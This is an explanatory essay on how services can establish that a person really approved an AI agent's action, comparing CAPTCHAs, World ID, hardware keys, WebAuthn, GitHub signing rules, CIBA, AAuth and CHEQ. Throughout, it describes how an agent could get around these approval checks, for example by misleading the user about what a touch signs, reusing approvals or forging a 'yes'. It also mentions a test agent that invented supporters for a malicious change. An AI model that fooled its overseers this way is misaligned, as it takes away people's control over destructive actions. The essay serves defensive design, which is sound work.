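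It is probably weaker by now, because newer models have replaced the ones in both tests. Training also helps. Zhang and colleagues trained a small open model and raised its success rate from 11% to 72%. Before training, it had failed mainly because it rarely pressed the submit button. An intermediate version solved 70.5% of the puzzles on the first attempt and 86% within five. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 99.8% within five, so it must fail some puzzles repeatedly. A website that offers a new puzzle after each failure would let the agent get past those.

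Even a puzzle that no agent could solve wouldn't show that a person approved the deletion. Ines's assistant could show her the puzzle with the message "Please solve this so that I can continue", wait for her to finish, and then press "Delete" itself without asking her about the customers. Westwood mentions commercial services that solve CAPTCHAs for others, so the person who solves the puzzle might not even be Ines.

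A CAPTCHA on a page that the server opens through a URL-mode input request can slow down simple scripts, but the server shouldn't rely on it to establish that a person clicked "Delete".

### One credential per person

Tests of this kind lose value as models improve. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes instead that a person prove once to a government or another trusted institution that they are human, for example by appearing at an office. The institution gives each person at most one credential, which they can then use to prove to any website that they are human without revealing who they are.

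In one possible design, it would work like this:

1. Ines visits the issuer, which checks that she is a person and that it hasn't already given her a credential.
2. Her phone creates a secret number *x*. The issuer adds a value derived from *x* to its list of valid credentials, without learning *x* itself.
3. When a website with the name *w* asks for proof, her phone computes the pseudonym *p* = H(*x*, *w*), where H is a hash function.
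4. The phone sends *p* together with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the website that *p* comes from a secret on the list but reveals nothing else about the secret.

If Ines returns to the same website, her phone computes the same *p*, so she can't pose as a second person. Another website has a different *w*, so it receives a different *p*. The two websites can't match their records of her, even with the issuer's help.

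Proof-of-personhood credentials work well against attacks that need many invented people. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 false responses would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven polls before the 2024 US presidential election. If every response required a credential, an attacker would need that many people to cooperate. The agent in AISI's test, which invented several supporters for its malicious change, could have presented at most one supporter for each credential it had.

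A credential doesn't stop its owner from delegating, though. A person could use theirs to enter a survey and let an agent answer the questions.

### World ID for agents

The best-known system of this kind is World ID. It belongs to World, an identity network co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman. World scans people's irises with a device called the Orb, and says the credential lets people prove they are real and unique without revealing their identity. In March 2026, World launched AgentKit, which extends the credential to AI agents.

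Browserbase, which provides browsers for agents, documents the process. The person who runs the agent goes through the Orb check once, then enters the agent's wallet in a public register called AgentBook. The wallet is a pair of cryptographic keys that can also make payments. When the agent uses a service, it signs its request with the wallet's private key, and the service looks up the wallet in AgentBook. Browserbase says this proves that "a real human is behind this agent".

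Worldcoin, named after the network's earlier brand, states in its developer instructions that each wallet is registered only once. A service can then count free requests per person rather than per agent. Exa's *World AgentKit* describes such an offer from a search service. Without the credential, one person could collect a thousand free trials by starting a thousand agents. Unchained reports that World has since opened AgentKit to people who use Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or OpenClaw.

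AgentKit cannot show that a person approved the customer deletion. Suppose Ines registers her assistant's wallet in March. At three o'clock one morning in December, while she is asleep, the database agent asks whether it may delete the records, and the assistant sends a signed "yes". The signature is new and valid, and the register shows that the wallet is linked to a unique human.

Tiago Sada, chief product officer of the company behind World, told Dataconomy that the badge shows "someone is a real and a unique human", and compared AgentKit to giving an agent power of attorney. A power of attorney lets one person sign for another who is absent, but the database agent needed Ines's own decision.

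### A new proof for each question

A personhood credential could do more if Ines had to use it for every answer. Let *h* and *n* again be the hash of the deletion and the one-time challenge. The database agent sends both to Ines's phone. The phone shows her the deletion and, only after she consents, produces a zero-knowledge proof that covers *p*, *h* and *n*. Nobody can reuse this proof on Thursday or attach it to a different list of customers. If the phone also checks her face or fingerprint each time, the proof is evidence that a person was there.

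| Evidence | Did a person act now? | Does it cover this deletion? | Was it Ines? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Solved CAPTCHA | Perhaps | No | Unknown |
| "Yes" signed with a registered wallet | Unknown | Yes, if the agent signs *h* | Unknown |
| New personhood proof over *h* and *n* | Yes, if the phone checks each time | Yes | Unknown, unless the server already links *p* to her |

Given the last entry, the database company could improve the check slightly by saving *p* when Ines first opens her account and rejecting approvals under any other pseudonym. It would then know that an accepted approval came from the same credential used to open the account, though it still wouldn't learn her name from the credential.

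Some products already let developers require a person's involvement during an agent's work. SecurityBrief describes an integration with the software company Vercel that lets a developer add a step requiring a human, and the workflow's records show when that happened. In *World AgentKit-backed HITL approvals for OpenClaw protected tools*, guardiola31337 offers a trial version of a plugin that pauses OpenClaw before it uses a protected tool and requests proof through World.

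The plugin comes closer to requiring a new proof for each question, but its settings can remove much of that benefit by letting one approval cover a whole session. The example configuration limits approvals for the tool that runs commands to 30 minutes. If Ines approves a command that lists files, the assistant could then delete them within that time without asking her again.

### Lending and selling credentials

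The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that a researcher found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Amazon Mechanical Turk worker accounts, which serve as proof that the holder is an acceptable survey respondent. People could buy and sell personhood credentials in the same way.

The damage from selling a credential depends on how often its owner has to take part. If registering once is enough, a seller can enter the buyer's wallet in the register, take the money and do nothing more, while the buyer's agents appear human-backed for months. If every answer needs a new proof and a face check, the seller has to be there each time, which makes selling slower and more expensive, though somebody could still earn a living by approving strangers' requests all day.

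A higher price matters most to an attacker who needs thousands of people, but deleting the retailer's customer records takes one approval. If the database company accepts any unique human, the attacker needs only one willing stranger, who may not know what they are approving.

Ines might also lend her credential, perhaps to a colleague who covers for her during a holiday. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports that the April 2026 version replaced a credential tied to one device with a recoverable account that works on several. This helps people who lose their phones, but it could also make lending easier unless the app checks who is holding each device.

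### Privacy, exclusion and the missing name

The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* notes that critics object to an identity system built on iris scans. People can't change their eyes the way they can change a stolen password. World responds that websites don't learn who the user is. The new version also lets users replace their keys and uses each identifying value only once so that websites can't combine their records. These measures limit what websites can find out, but users must still trust whoever carries out the scan.

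In reply to such concerns, Adler and colleagues say that a personhood credential needn't involve biometrics and that people should be able to choose among several issuers. But if five issuers each give Ines one credential and don't compare their lists, she can appear as five people.

Any system that requires a credential shuts out people who can't or don't want to get one. According to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), World has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up. It now offers easier ways to join. Biometric Update lists three levels of assurance, from lowest to highest: a selfie, an official identity document and the Orb. The selfie reaches more people but gives the server weaker evidence. If the database company creates an exception for employees who refuse all three, an agent can try to use the exception too.

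Anonymity helps someone who wants to post in a forum without being tracked, but it's a drawback when a company needs to know who ordered a deletion. If the retailer's customers complain, the database company can produce a valid proof that some unique human agreed, but it can't identify the person accountable. It could also require Ines to log in with her work account, which would supply a name. But then the proof that she is unique adds little, because the retailer already knows its employees. The database company still needs evidence that the employee named in the login was present and approved this particular deletion.

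## Hardware keys and signed code merges

Programmers need the same kind of evidence when an agent writes code for them, and some get it from a key that signs only after a physical action. In Ben Goldhaber's small working system, a coding agent can save changes freely, but its code reaches the main branch, the version of the project that everyone relies on, only with a signature made with a fingerprint reader or a security key.

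A security key is a small device, usually plugged into a USB port, that holds a private key. As *Laptops all have built-in security tokens these days* (2026) explains, the private key never leaves the device. A program can only send data to the device, which signs it after somebody presses a button or touches a sensor. Many laptops and phones now contain a chip that does the same with a fingerprint reader.

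### From the agent's branch to the main branch

Suppose Tomas, the retailer's programmer, adopts this arrangement with Claude Code and keeps his project on GitHub, a website where programmers store and combine code. It could work like this:

1. The agent works on its own branch, a parallel version of the project, and commits there without a signature.
2. Tomas reads the changes and combines them into one new commit on his computer.
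3. Git, the program that records the project's history, sends this commit to the key. Tomas touches the sensor and the key signs.
4. Tomas sends the commit to GitHub, which checks the signature against the public keys registered to his account. A rule on the main branch rejects commits without a valid signature.

The second step matters because, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*, the rule applies to every commit that enters the branch. If the agent made forty unsigned commits, Tomas can't satisfy the rule by adding a signed forty-first. He could sign all forty, and *Remote commit signing* (Haack, 2026) describes a command that does this, with a fingerprint prompt for each commit. But hardly anyone would read each change before approving the prompt.

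The signature covers a hash that depends on every file in the project, along with the hash of the previous commit, so changing one character or moving the commit elsewhere in the history breaks the signature. It doesn't cover the branch name. If Tomas signs an experiment meant for a test branch, an agent that can write to the main branch could push the same signed commit there, as long as the commit descends from the latest one on main.

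Tomas therefore has to reserve his signature for code he is ready to release. Haack signs every commit, including those from long-running Claude Code sessions, and approves each signature on an Apple Watch or iPad. This stops malware from signing unnoticed, but GitHub can't use the signature to distinguish commits that release finished work from those that save progress.

GitHub can't tell whether a touch took place either, because the signature looks the same with or without one. A program called Secretive manages Haack's keys, which are in the Mac's security chip. If the user doesn't tick "Requires Authentication" when creating a key, the chip signs for any program running under that user's account without asking. Secretive also lets the user keep an approval active for a while, and the chip signs without asking during that time too.

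### Signatures that nobody had to touch a key for

GitHub's rule accepts any signature it can verify, which leaves several ways around Tomas's key.

One is GitHub's own key, which the site automatically uses to sign commits that users make through its web pages, according to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*. The site marks these commits "Verified", so an agent operating Tomas's logged-in browser could get that mark without anyone touching a hardware key.

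*(Un)signed commits*, a post by the merge-automation company Mergify, describes a related gap. On a branch that required signed commits, GitHub refused an ordinary merge of unsigned commits but allowed a squash merge, which condenses them into one commit and signs it with GitHub's key. Mergify reported this as a security flaw, and GitHub replied that it was how the feature worked. GitHub now says that only the author of a proposed change can squash it into such a branch on the site. This rule would not stop an agent that proposed the change from Tomas's account.

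Some agents also have their own keys. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced that Copilot, its coding agent, has signed all its commits since April. Before that, the rule kept Copilot out of any project that used it. *Sandboxing coding agents* recommends giving agents a separate signing key and an author name that is clearly not human. This labels the agent's commits well, but if Tomas registers the agent's key to his GitHub account, those commits will satisfy the rule that was supposed to stop them.

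Tomas can close these gaps with a stricter check. GitHub lets a project require a check from a specific app to pass before a merge, and that app could accept only signatures from a short list of keys that need a touch. He would also have to apply the rules to administrators, whom GitHub exempts by default, and give the agent an account that can't change the settings.

### GitHub's rules on approving an agent's code

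GitHub handles approvals separately from signatures. A programmer or agent proposes a change by opening a pull request, and the project can require a certain number of approvals before anyone merges it. Authors can't approve their own pull requests. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* extends this rule to people who assign work to Copilot, and its *Review output from Copilot* likewise tells users that their own approval of a Copilot pull request won't count. If Tomas gives Copilot a bug to fix, a colleague has to approve the result. Without this rule, Tomas could avoid a second person's review by having Copilot write the code.

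Until this autumn, a Copilot review couldn't replace Petra's. On 1 September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let Copilot's approval count towards the required number. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can restrict it to certain files, and any new commit cancels the approval.

A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's full review to pull requests written by Copilot's coding agent. GitHub describes Copilot's approval as equivalent to a teammate's but doesn't say whether it counts on those pull requests. If it does, one Copilot agent could write a change and another could supply the only required approval. Projects can also merge pull requests automatically once they have the required approvals, so Tomas might not make another decision after assigning the work.

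The reviewer reads its instructions from the branch under review, so an agent could change the code and the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request. It also skips files that list the outside packages a project installs, though a malicious package can do as much harm as malicious code. An administrator who turns on Copilot approvals should use the file restrictions to require a person's approval for changes to both kinds of file.

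GitHub records who started the work. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), each commit names Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, and links to the session log. An MCP server that receives `accept` gets no such record. However, Petra's approval is only a click in a logged-in browser, which an agent controlling that browser could also make. Goldhaber's arrangement requires a physical action from the person who lets the code through.

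### What a passkey signs

The database company can ask Ines for a physical action as well, by requiring a passkey on the page with the "Delete" button. Passkeys work through WebAuthn, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). W3C's *Web Authentication* calls the device or program that holds the key an authenticator. Here is how Ines could approve the deletion:

1. When Ines first registers, her authenticator creates a key pair for the database company's site. The site stores the public key.
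2. For the deletion, the server sends a challenge, which it can compute from *h* and *n*, again the hash of the deletion and a nonce.
3. The browser writes the challenge into a short record, *C*, and adds the origin, the web address of the page that made the request.
4. The authenticator waits for Ines to touch it. It then creates the authenticator data, *A*, which contains a hash of the site's name, a byte of flags and a counter.
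5. The authenticator signs both parts:

*s* = Sign(private key, *A* and H(*C*)),

where H is again a hash function. The server checks the signature, the challenge, the origin, the site's name and the flags.

The origin check protects Ines against imitation pages. W3C (2025) requires browsers and authenticators to let only the site that created a passkey use it. If the assistant sends Ines to a copy of the page at another address, the browser won't let the copy use her passkey. A program that communicates with a security key without a trustworthy browser in between can write any origin into *C*, but it would still need her touch.

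Git signatures contain less information than this. The security chip in Haack's Mac produces an ordinary signature without flags. If Tomas uses a security key through SSH, a common system for secure connections, the signature includes a flags byte and a counter. Whoever checks the code could then reject signatures made without a touch.

### Reading the flags byte

A byte has eight bits, each 0 or 1. WebAuthn gives these meanings to four of them:

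| Value of the bit | Meaning if it is 1 |
| :- | :- |
| 1 | User presence: somebody touched or otherwise activated the authenticator |
| 4 | User verification: a fingerprint, face, PIN or similar check succeeded |
| 8 | The authenticator's maker allows copies of the key on other devices |
| 16 | A backup copy of the key exists |

Suppose Ines's authenticator returns the byte 0x01, which is 00000001 in binary. Only the last bit is on, which means that somebody touched the device but the device didn't check who, so it could have been a colleague at Ines's desk.

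The byte 0x05 is 00000101 in binary, so the presence bit (1) and the verification bit (4) are both set. The device accepted a fingerprint or a PIN, but the byte doesn't show which. The difference matters because many security keys have no keypad, so users type the PIN on the computer. A program that recorded the PIN could enter it again later, and a colleague's touch would then be enough to produce 0x05.

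The signature covers the flags, so the assistant can't change 0x01 to 0x05 on the way to the server. But by default, WebAuthn asks for user verification where it is available and accepts a reply without it. If the database company checks the signature but not the user verification flag, it will accept 0x01 for the deletion.

### Software keys, synced passkeys and attestation

A device that follows the standard sets the flags according to what happened, but a program can write 0x05 with no person present. It can create its own key pair, register the public key with the server and sign any flags. WebAuthn also defines virtual authenticators for automated website testing, and a developer can configure one so that its simulated user always consents and passes verification.

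To approve the deletion this way, the assistant would need its own key on Ines's account. It might get one if it controls her browser when she first registers, or if the site lets anyone who is logged in add a passkey. The database company should therefore require an existing key before it accepts a new one, and check Ines's identity another way when she registers her first key.

Synced passkeys fall between hardware and software keys. Apple, Google and makers of password managers copy these keys among a user's devices, so Ines doesn't lose access when she loses her phone. A verified signature from such a key typically has the flags byte 0x1D (16 + 8 + 4 + 1 = 29). The flags indicate that copies exist, but not where they are. The key is only as safe as the account that syncs it and the least secure device that holds it. If one copy is in a password manager on the laptop where the agent runs,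 the company is relying on that program to check for a person before it signs.

Hardware attestation gives the server more reason to trust the flags. When a device creates a new key, it can also sign the public key with a second key that the manufacturer installed. The server checks this signature against the manufacturer's certificate to identify the device model. If that model keeps its keys in hardware and never signs without a touch, the server can rely on the presence flag.

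Attestation can reduce privacy. If every device had a unique attestation key, any two websites that requested attestation could recognise the same device and combine their data about its owner. WebAuthn is otherwise designed to prevent this. According to W3C, a website can't detect that a user has passkeys for other sites. Manufacturers usually reduce the risk by giving the same attestation key to a large batch of devices, at least 100,000 under the industry's guideline. But if an attacker extracts the key from one device, they can use software to impersonate any device in the batch, and websites must then either accept the fakes or stop trusting the whole batch.

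Websites receive attestation only if they ask for it, and synced passkeys generally don't provide it. If the database company required attestation from all its customers, many people would have to buy a security key. The retailer can require it more easily because it can issue keys to the ten employees who may delete customer data. It already knows who has which key, so the employees lose little privacy.

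Even an attested device can be tricked. An employee who is tired of pressing the button could build a small machine to press it, and a plain touch sensor might register each press as a person's. A fingerprint reader makes this much harder.

### The screen beside the key

Most security keys have no screen, so an agent that controls the page can still mislead Ines about what she is signing, as in the earlier "12 test records" example.

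*Touch-to-operate password-store with YubiKey 4* describes the same weakness in a password manager that needs a touch to decrypt each password. Malware can use a touch meant for one password to decrypt another, but it gets only one password per touch, so it can't copy the whole collection at once.

Tomas could lose control of a merge if an agent on his computer is compromised. He asks Git to sign the code he has reviewed, but the agent has submitted a different commit first. The prompt appears as expected, and his touch signs the agent's commit. The agent then displays an error message, so Tomas touches the sensor again and signs the right commit. He now has two signed commits and remembers only a small glitch. Haack rightly treats an unexpected prompt as an alarm, but Tomas was expecting this one.

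Approving signatures on a separate device doesn't necessarily make them safer. In Haack's setup, the approval prompt appears on the device Haack is holding, while the code is on a Mac at home. The Mac sends the signing requests, and Haack warns that anyone with full control of it could send their own. Haack accepts this risk because Haack owns the Mac and every request needs a biometric check, but Claude Code also runs on that Mac.

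*cc-sudo*, a tool for approving an agent's commands on a Mac, gives more of the work to a program that the agent can't normally change. This program hashes the exact command, creates a new nonce and requests a fingerprint. It also checks that the fingerprint request comes from the genuine helper program. If the signature is valid, it runs the command it hashed, so the agent can't substitute another. This protects Tomas as long as the agent has only an ordinary user's rights. An agent with full control of the Mac could replace the checking program.

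A touch without verification doesn't identify a specific person, and neither a touch nor a fingerprint shows what the person thought they were signing. Press coverage sometimes overlooks these limits. Tech Times' *YubiKey 5.8 ships hardware-backed authorization for AI agent workflows*, for example, describes new software for Yubico's security keys as providing proof that "a specific, physically present human signed".

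The new software also includes an early version of a WebAuthn extension for signing any data, such as a document or a record of an agent's action. Ordinary WebAuthn signs only its own fixed structure, so other data has to be included in the challenge. *Add "sign" extension* (Lundberg, 2024) lists general-purpose signatures with security keys, "possibly unattended", among the uses, so a signature made through the extension doesn't by itself show that someone touched the key. Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics* lists the extension under a heading that includes "Agentic approval", but Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview* says the extension will change and warns against using it in production yet.

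### Attempts at a trusted display

A trusted display is a screen, or a mode of a screen, that untrusted software can't alter. Google introduced one for phones in 2018 as Android Protected Confirmation. An app supplies a short text, and a protected part of the processor takes over the screen to show it. The user confirms by pressing a physical button. The hardware then signs the displayed text and any extra data from the app. Ordinary apps, and even a compromised copy of Android, can't change the text or press the button.

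This would suit Ines well. The database company could have her phone display "Delete 1,240 customer records, including 31 with open complaints" and add *h* and *n* as extra data. The signature would show that this sentence was on the screen when somebody pressed the button. But phone makers don't have to support the feature and few do, so the company would need another method for people whose phones lack it.

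WebAuthn once had something similar. Its first version, from March 2019, defined two extensions for confirming transactions. The server sent a text in one and an image in the other, and the authenticator was supposed to display it and include it in what it signed. Browsers didn't adopt them, and the second version, from April 2021, dropped them. The third version became a finished standard on 25 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*, and it doesn't bring them back. New features will have to wait for a fourth version.

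A narrower standard, Secure Payment Confirmation, is still available for online payments. The browser displays the amount and the payee and includes them in what the authenticator signs. This protects the display from a malicious web page but not from an agent that controls the whole computer.

A small trusted screen would help Tomas less than Ines. It can show an amount, a payee or a sentence about customers, but nobody can review nine hundred lines of code on it, and a commit hash would mean nothing to him. He would do better to fetch the agent's branch on a second computer that the agent can't reach, and read and sign the code there.

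### The six questions after a touch

The table compares Ines's passkey approval with a merge that Tomas signs on his own computer, assuming that her approval covers *h* and *n*, has the flags byte 0x05 and comes from a hardware key with attestation.

| Question | Tomas's signed merge | Ines's passkey approval |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Did a person act at that moment? | Yes, if the key needs a touch every time, which GitHub doesn't check | Yes, if the device works as its maker describes |
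| Which person was it? | Someone who could use a key registered to Tomas | Someone whose fingerprint or PIN the device accepts |
| Did that person have the authority? | Unknown from the signature | Unknown from the signature |
| Does it concern exactly this action? | It covers the exact code but not the branch | Yes |
| Is it fresh? | Partly: it fits one place in the history but has no expiry date | Yes, if the server accepts *n* only once |
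| Did the person see and understand it? | Unknown | Unknown |

To settle the question about authority, GitHub checks its list of who may write to the main branch. The database company would need an up-to-date list of the retailer's employees. For the last question, a trusted display could confirm that the right text was in front of Ines, but not that she read it.

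## Asking the person over a separate channel

A passkey can show that Ines touched her device, but the assistant may still control the page where she read what the touch was for. The database company can avoid this by asking her over a separate channel, a path from whoever is asking to the person that doesn't pass through the agent whose action is in question. The company could send a prompt to her phone, for example, as long as the assistant can't operate the phone.

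Three published designs use a separate channel to different degrees. CIBA, a finished sign-in standard, can send the whole question to Ines's phone. In AAuth, a draft protocol for agents, the assistant often passes her a link to where she answers. CHEQ, a draft that expired in April 2026, also sends links through the assistant, but it produces a signed description of the exact action.

### CIBA and the prompt on Ines's phone

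With OpenID Connect, people normally log in to a service in the browser they are already using. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines a variant, CIBA, that moves the login to another device. A bank teller can use it to check a customer's identity, and a shopper can use it to authorise a payment at a till. The request may start on a device that the user doesn't control, such as a petrol pump, so the user never enters a password there. Fernandez and colleagues don't discuss AI agents, but Ines's assistant is in much the same position as the pump.

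Suppose the retailer's employees log in through an identity provider, a service that checks who they are and vouches for them to other companies. The database company has registered with this provider. When the assistant requests the deletion, this happens:

1. The database company sends a request straight to the provider.
2. The provider checks which company is asking and immediately returns a request number and an expiry time.
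3. The provider sends a prompt to Ines's phone. She proves who she is, reads the message, and accepts or refuses.
4. The provider gives the result to the database company.

The assistant takes no part in these steps. If the assistant, rather than the database company, were registered with the provider, it would write the message and collect the result, and the company would again depend on what the assistant passed on.

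Without the parts that identify the company, the request could look like this:

```
scope=openid
login_hint=ines
binding_message=Delete 1240 customers W4SCT
requested_expiry=600
```

`login_hint` identifies the person the provider should ask. The company may get this name from any source, but it should use its own account records, because an assistant that supplies the name could pick a colleague who approves everything.

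`binding_message` is a short text displayed on both devices. The standard's sample contains only the code W4SCT. A shopper who sees the same code on the till and the phone knows that the prompt belongs to this payment. Comparing codes helps Ines less, because the assistant may control her laptop's screen. If the assistant has started a second, unwanted deletion, it can show that deletion's code on the laptop, and the codes on the two devices will match.

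A description of the action is more useful because she can judge it without looking at the laptop. But the message is optional, and Fernandez and colleagues recommend keeping it short and using a limited set of characters. "Delete 1240 customers" fits, but a warning about the 31 customers with open complaints might not. ConnectID's rules for requesting identity details through CIBA (2026) require a message with a readable statement of purpose.

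Anyone who knew Ines's username could try to flood her phone with prompts. To prevent this, a provider can give her a user code, a secret that she must tell the asking company before the provider will contact her. The company is not allowed to store the code, so she has to supply it each time. This works badly with agents. If Ines types the code into her assistant's chat window, the assistant can reuse it, and if the assistant needs the code at three in the morning, nobody is there to type it. The code only allows the provider to send the prompt, and Ines still has to approve the deletion on her phone.

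The company chooses one of three delivery modes when it registers:

- In poll mode, it keeps asking the provider for the result, by default at least five seconds apart.
- In ping mode, the provider notifies it that the result is ready, and the company then fetches it.
- In push mode, the provider sends it the result directly.

For ping and push, the company includes a secret in its original request. The provider has to return this secret with its message, so the company can reject forged notifications.

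The error is `access_denied` if Ines refuses and `expired_token` if she doesn't answer in time. This is an improvement on MCP, where `decline` doesn't always mean the user refused.

If Ines accepts, the company receives an access token and an ID token. The ID token is the provider's signed statement about the login. It names the provider, Ines and the company, and gives its issue and expiry times. In push mode it also includes the request number. The sample tokens have no field for the message or the action, so the company has to record that this request number belongs to *h*, the hash of the deletion.

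That record is enough to run the right deletion, but it is weaker evidence in a dispute. The token shows only that Ines logged in and authorised something. Only the company's own files link her approval to these 1,240 customers, so the retailer would have to trust those files unless the identity provider had kept a copy of the message.

### AAuth and the person server

Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard for giving apps access to users' accounts, proposed AAuth in *Agent Auth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026). Version 11, *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), dates from 25 September. AAuth is still one person's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, and Hardt describes the existing software for it as exploratory. *AAuth* (White, 2025) describes a different protocol with the same name.

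In Hardt's protocol, every agent signs every request with its own key. A server that needs a person's input can put the request on hold and return the address of a web page, a code, and a second address where the agent can check for the result. The assistant opens the page in Ines's browser or shows her the link. She logs in and decides, and the assistant keeps checking until it learns that the request succeeded, failed or timed out.

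If the page belongs to the database company, this is close to MCP's URL mode. The code matches Ines's browser session to the waiting request. It must contain at least 40 random bits (about 1.1 trillion possibilities), and the server must stop accepting guesses after a few failures. These requirements make it hard for strangers to guess the code, but the assistant already has it, so Hardt forbids servers to treat the code as approval.

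AAuth can also involve a person server, a service that Ines chooses to manage her agents and obtain her consent. The exchange then has five steps:

1. The assistant asks the database company for permission to delete customers and presents a token in which the person server identifies Ines.
2. The company returns a signed token describing the access that the assistant needs.
3. The assistant takes this token to the person server.
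4. The person server asks Ines.
5. If she agrees, the person server issues an auth token that works only with the assistant's key. The assistant presents it to the company.

*How AAuth Brings Human Approval Into AI Agent Authorization* traces an earlier version of this exchange using a test agent (Jiménez). The person server gave the agent a link and the code 9Z3N-K7GZ, and the agent displayed a QR code for the user to scan.

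An attacker could exploit this by sending Ines a link to the attacker's own request. Hardt wants the person server to show which agent made the request, what it is trying to reach and what access it would get, so that she can recognise a request she didn't start. It is safer for the person server to contact her directly, for example through a push notification. The agent is then told only that an approval is pending, so there is no link to swap. Among AAuth's ways to obtain consent, only direct contact gives Ines a separate channel from start to finish.

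On the consent page, the person server must visibly distinguish the company's description from the assistant's. If the assistant writes "Removing a few test records" and the company's text is "Delete customers", Ines sees both and knows who wrote each. She can also question the assistant from this page, which shows its replies as the assistant's claims. None of the MCP or A2A forms described earlier offers her this.

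But the company can't tell whether she was asked. The person server may leave decisions to another program, a supervision server, and Hardt specifies that "Nothing an agent, resource, or AS sees changes with who supervises". (A resource here is a server such as the database company's, and an AS is a server that applies the resource's access rules.) Hardt also expects some person servers to answer routine requests from a standing policy, without asking anyone. If Ines finds reviews tedious, she could choose a person server that approves every clean-up, and the company would receive the same kind of token.

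An auth token can also be too broad for this purpose. It normally grants a scope, a named type of access such as "delete customers", without listing the records. Within one approved job, the person server should also reuse Ines's earlier consent for the same server and scope, so she might not see a second question. A companion draft allows more detailed requests. For a single large deletion, the company could instead list the customers on its own page and record her decision next to *h*.

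AAuth has another feature that looks more like an input request. An agent can send a question to the person server, which delivers it to the user and returns the answer to the agent. If the assistant forwards "Delete 1,240 customer records?" this way, Ines sees the question, but the database company still receives only the assistant's account of her answer.

### CHEQ and the signed description of an action

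Rosenberg, White and Jennings (2025) open *CHEQ* with a traveller who discusses economy and business class at length with an AI travel agent and then tells it to book. The model misreads the conversation and buys a business-class ticket that the traveller can't afford. To catch such mistakes, *CHEQ* adds a confirmation server that shows the user the airline's description of the booking rather than the model's.

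For the customer clean-up, the process would work like this:

1. The assistant asks the database company to delete the customers. The company requires confirmation when an agent requests a deletion, so it returns three web addresses.
2. The assistant keeps the address where it can later collect the result, and passes the other two to Ines's browser.
3. The browser opens the confirmation server at one address and gives it the other, which leads to the details of the deletion. Ines logs in.
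4. The confirmation server fetches a description that the company has signed, and shows it to her.
5. If she accepts, the confirmation server adds its own signature and sends the description to the company. If she refuses, it reports the refusal.
6. The company acts on her decision, and the assistant collects the result.

The signed description is called a CHEQ object. Without the address of the function that deletes the records, it could look like this:

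```json
{
  "version": 1.0,
  "operation name": "Delete customers",
  "inputs": {
    "parameters": [
      {
        "parameter name": "customer list",
        "parameter description": "1,240 customers, 31 with open complaints",
        "parameter value": "7d1f...c3"
      }
    ]
  },
  "date": "9 November 2026, 10:15 UTC"
}
```

The value could be a hash of the list. The signatures cover both the description and the value, so the object preserves the words the confirmation server was supposed to show Ines. CIBA's token contains neither the description nor the value.

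The confirmation server, not Ines, signs after she clicks, so an intruder who controlled that server could approve deletions in her name. The sample object also lacks her name, a nonce and an expiry date. The company can still prevent reuse because the address for the details belongs to one transaction, but an outsider who has only the object couldn't tell who approved the deletion.

Rosenberg and colleagues want users to be able to choose a trusted outside organisation to run the confirmation server, so that all of each user's approvals are recorded in one place. They expect some people to object to this, and many companies to run their own server, which is simpler but weakens the evidence. If the database company supplies both signatures, the retailer has little reason to accept the object as independent proof.

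The company also has to notice that an agent is calling. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest checking the program's registered identity, its network address or the type of account. An assistant operating Ines's logged-in browser could look like Ines on all three checks, and the company would then delete the records without asking for confirmation.

### Carrying CHEQ through MCP and A2A

In MCP, the three addresses would travel in an extended form of elicitation. In A2A, the agent that needs confirmation would hand them to the agent that called it, and so on until they reached the user. This would help when a data-quality agent sits between Ines's assistant and the database agent. The assistant and the data-quality agent would pass on the addresses instead of rewording the question, so Ines would read the company's own description, including the number 1,240. Either agent could still lose or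 withhold the addresses, but then the company wouldn't delete anything.

Rosenberg and colleagues published their last version in October 2025, a month before MCP added URL mode. A server can now partly achieve this by sending the client a link that already identifies the deletion.

CHEQ can also keep private information from the agent. In the draft's example, a bank offers agents a function called "transfer funds" that accepts no account numbers or amounts. The user enters these on the bank's page, and the agent learns only that the transfer took place. The database company could do the same if it needed Ines to enter the password for an encrypted backup before it deleted anything. But in this variant the company runs the confirmation page itself and nobody creates a CHEQ object, so the company has no signed description to show later.

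Voice assistants are a harder case. The program that handles speech would fetch the description, read it aloud, listen for the user's approval and send that to the confirmation server. Rosenberg and colleagues allow this program to run together with the agent. If Ines's assistant does both the reading and the listening, it can report a "yes" without asking her.

The draft is also unfinished. It has only placeholders where it should define the format of the addresses, the object and the messages, so two companies couldn't build compatible software from it. It expired on 22 April 2026, and its entry in the IETF's register of drafts (Rosenberg and colleagues) shows no later version. The IETF draft *counter-sign* (July 2026) has a similar aim, but in that design the people who approve an action sign it with their own keys.

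### What the database company holds afterwards

| Design | What the company holds | Whom it must trust | What ties the answer to this deletion |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| CIBA | A token in which the identity provider states that Ines logged in | The identity provider | The company's own record of the request number |
| AAuth with the company's page | Its own record of Ines's decision | Its own login system | The company's own record |
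| AAuth with a person server | A token for a type of access, delivered by the assistant | The person server | Usually nothing more exact than the scope |
| CHEQ | A description of the deletion with two signatures | The confirmation server | The signed description |

CIBA gives the company good evidence of who answered, and CHEQ of what the answer was about. To get both today, a company would have to combine them itself, for instance by asking the identity provider to sign *h* along with Ines's identity. The CIBA standard allows this because it lets others define additional request parameters, but every provider would have to support the new parameter.

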